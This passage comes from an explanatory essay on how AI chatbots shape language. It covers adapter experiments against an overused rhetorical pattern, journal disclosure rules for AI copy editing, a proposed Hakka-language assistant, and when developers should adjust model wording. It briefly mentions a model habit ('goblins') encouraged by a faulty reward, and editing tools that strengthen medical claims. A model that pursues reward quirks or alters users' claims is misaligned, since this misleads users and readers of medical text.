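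Boggia also trained an adapter, a small set of extra weights that can be attached to a model and removed again. The first version learned from 570 pairs of emphatic and plain answers, with the plain one marked as better. It made the problem worse, raising the rate from 60.3 to 68.9, which suggests that correcting preference data may not be enough on its own, at least with so few examples. A second version learned directly from 797 plain answers and cut the rate from 75.4 to 1.7. Boggia then varied the adapter's strength:

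| Strength | Speeches | Argument | Promotional text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64.5 | 51.3 | 68.5 |
| 0.25 | 33.3 | 38.2 | 96.0 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 37.5 | 32.7 |
| 0.75 | 0 | 12.3 | 7.7 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 |
| Human rate | about 14 | about 12 | no figure |

The adapter setting that works for argument removes the pattern from speeches entirely, and a quarter of full strength makes promotional text worse. Each figure comes from only 12 texts, so some of this variation may be chance, but a developer would still have to tune the adapter for each genre. Two other remedies need no training. Generating six answers and keeping the one with the fewest instances of the pattern cut the overall rate from 59.9 to 20.9, and having the model rewrite its draft cut the rate to zero. Both require more computation per answer.

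The human target may be too high. When people checked an early Italian version of the detector by hand, 82 per cent of its hits in model text were real instances of the pattern, but only 17 per cent of its hits in human text were. If the human baselines contain a similar share of false hits, people use the pattern far less often than 14 times per 10,000 words, and a model that matched that figure would still overuse it.

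Boggia checked only informally whether the remedies changed what the texts meant. This matters because the pattern is sometimes informative. For example, a patient who reads in a leaflet that a drug "is not a cure but a treatment" may need both halves of the sentence.

### What journals can require

Journals can set conditions for publication, though they can't retrain a chatbot. Since 2023, the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors has recommended that journals ask authors to disclose their use of AI. The committee also says that a chatbot can't be an author and that people remain responsible for everything they submit. Publishers differ over routine editing. In 2025, Springer Nature's policy did not require authors to declare AI-assisted copy editing, meaning improvements to the grammar, readability, style and tone of human-written text.

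Exempting AI copy editing from disclosure lets authors who write in a second language get help without attracting suspicion. It also spares readers declarations that carry little information, now that most biomedical papers show signs of AI assistance.

But the exemption depends on what the author wanted from the tool, so it can cover edits that damage the meaning. In the essay-editing experiment, a grammar correction reversed a writer's comparison. An author who didn't notice such a change could honestly regard the correction as copy editing and leave it undeclared.

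Under a more useful rule, authors would compare the claims in the edited abstract with those in their own draft. Journals could provide software that highlights changes to numbers, negations and words such as "may". The comparison would take a few minutes and would catch an accidental change even if the journal didn't know which chatbot the authors had used. It would not stop authors from exaggerating deliberately, so reviewers would still have to compare the claims with the evidence.

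Journals have less reason to restrict the use of "delve". Their editors can already apply a house style and cut words that add nothing. Rejecting a paper because its vocabulary sounds artificial would punish authors for a fault an editor could quickly fix. Journal rules also cannot change the language of cover letters, private messages or podcasts.

### Bringing Hakka back into wider use

Some communities may want AI to affect their language more rather than less. In *From Algorithmic Marginalization to AI-Mediated Re-Centering*, Chang (2026) asks whether AI could help people in Taiwan use Hakka, a Chinese language, in more areas of life. Earlier surveys linked Hakka's decline across generations to television, migration away from Hakka-speaking areas and marriage between speakers of different languages.

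AI could add to that decline by making another language more convenient to use. A woman who speaks Hakka at home might ask a chatbot to help with a letter, get clumsy Hakka mixed with Mandarin, and switch to Mandarin to save time. She would still value Hakka but have one less use for it. If enough people did the same, they would also produce less Hakka text for future models to learn from. Chang presents this as a hypothesis to test, with no evidence yet that it is happening.

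A Hakka assistant might reverse the process if it meets several conditions Chang sets. Its data should cover different dialects, generations and everyday kinds of speech, and record where each example came from. The model has to use that variety in its answers, and people need to be able to complete real tasks with it. Hakka communities should also have the power to correct the assistant and decide how others may use their recordings, not just give their opinion of a finished product.

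The main danger is that the assistant could spread one variety of Hakka and weaken the others. If most of its recordings are of Sixian, the most widely spoken variety in Taiwan, a speaker of another variety might find it "correcting" her grandmother's words. The amount of Hakka online could grow even as its varieties became more alike. Chang accepts some standardisation, because shared forms help teachers and learners, but wants the speaker to choose it.

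Community control won't settle every dispute, because speakers disagree about spelling, new words and what counts as authentic. Official experts and speakers of the larger varieties may also have more influence. Simply giving models cultural information may not help either. In one experiment that Chang cites, web search improved models' factual answers about cultures but could also make their judgements more stereotyped.

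The proposal is worth trying on a small scale, with some of the money going to recordings and teaching that would be useful even if the assistant failed. The trial should be judged by whether people use more Hakka months later, including with one another, because the amount of text the assistant generates would show very little. Chang accepts that no assistant can replace parents who speak the language to their children.

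### Leaving language to its speakers

Someone could accept the Hakka project, because speakers would run it, and still want developers to leave English alone. People can drop words they dislike, and some seem to have dropped "delve" without a ban. Developers have no special insight into which words English needs. It also seems odd to worry that a few companies can influence how millions of people write, and then ask those companies to do it more deliberately.

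However, a model has no natural vocabulary for a developer to leave alone, because its wording already depends on the text the developer collected, the raters it hired and the answers it rewarded. If OpenAI had left the goblins in place, it would have favoured what a faulty reward had encouraged over what its users preferred. Doing nothing about the overuse of "underscore" similarly favours whatever caused it. To leave language to its speakers, a developer may therefore have to change its model so that it influences them less.

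Developers affect language even when they don't intervene, but that doesn't make every intervention equally acceptable. A developer has good reason to undo a habit that its own training created and few people want. It has even better reason to stop an editing tool from strengthening medical claims, since the stronger claims can harm patients and authors didn't ask for them. It has much less right to decide which of two disputed political terms everyone should use.

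Yet a chatbot that discusses immigration has to use some term for people who lack legal immigration status. It can follow the user's term if she has used one, which at least avoids correcting her. If she hasn't, any default will favour some people's usage, even a rule to alternate between "illegal" and "undocumented". The developer should then publish the default and the reasons for it, so that people who object know what to challenge, and let users change it.
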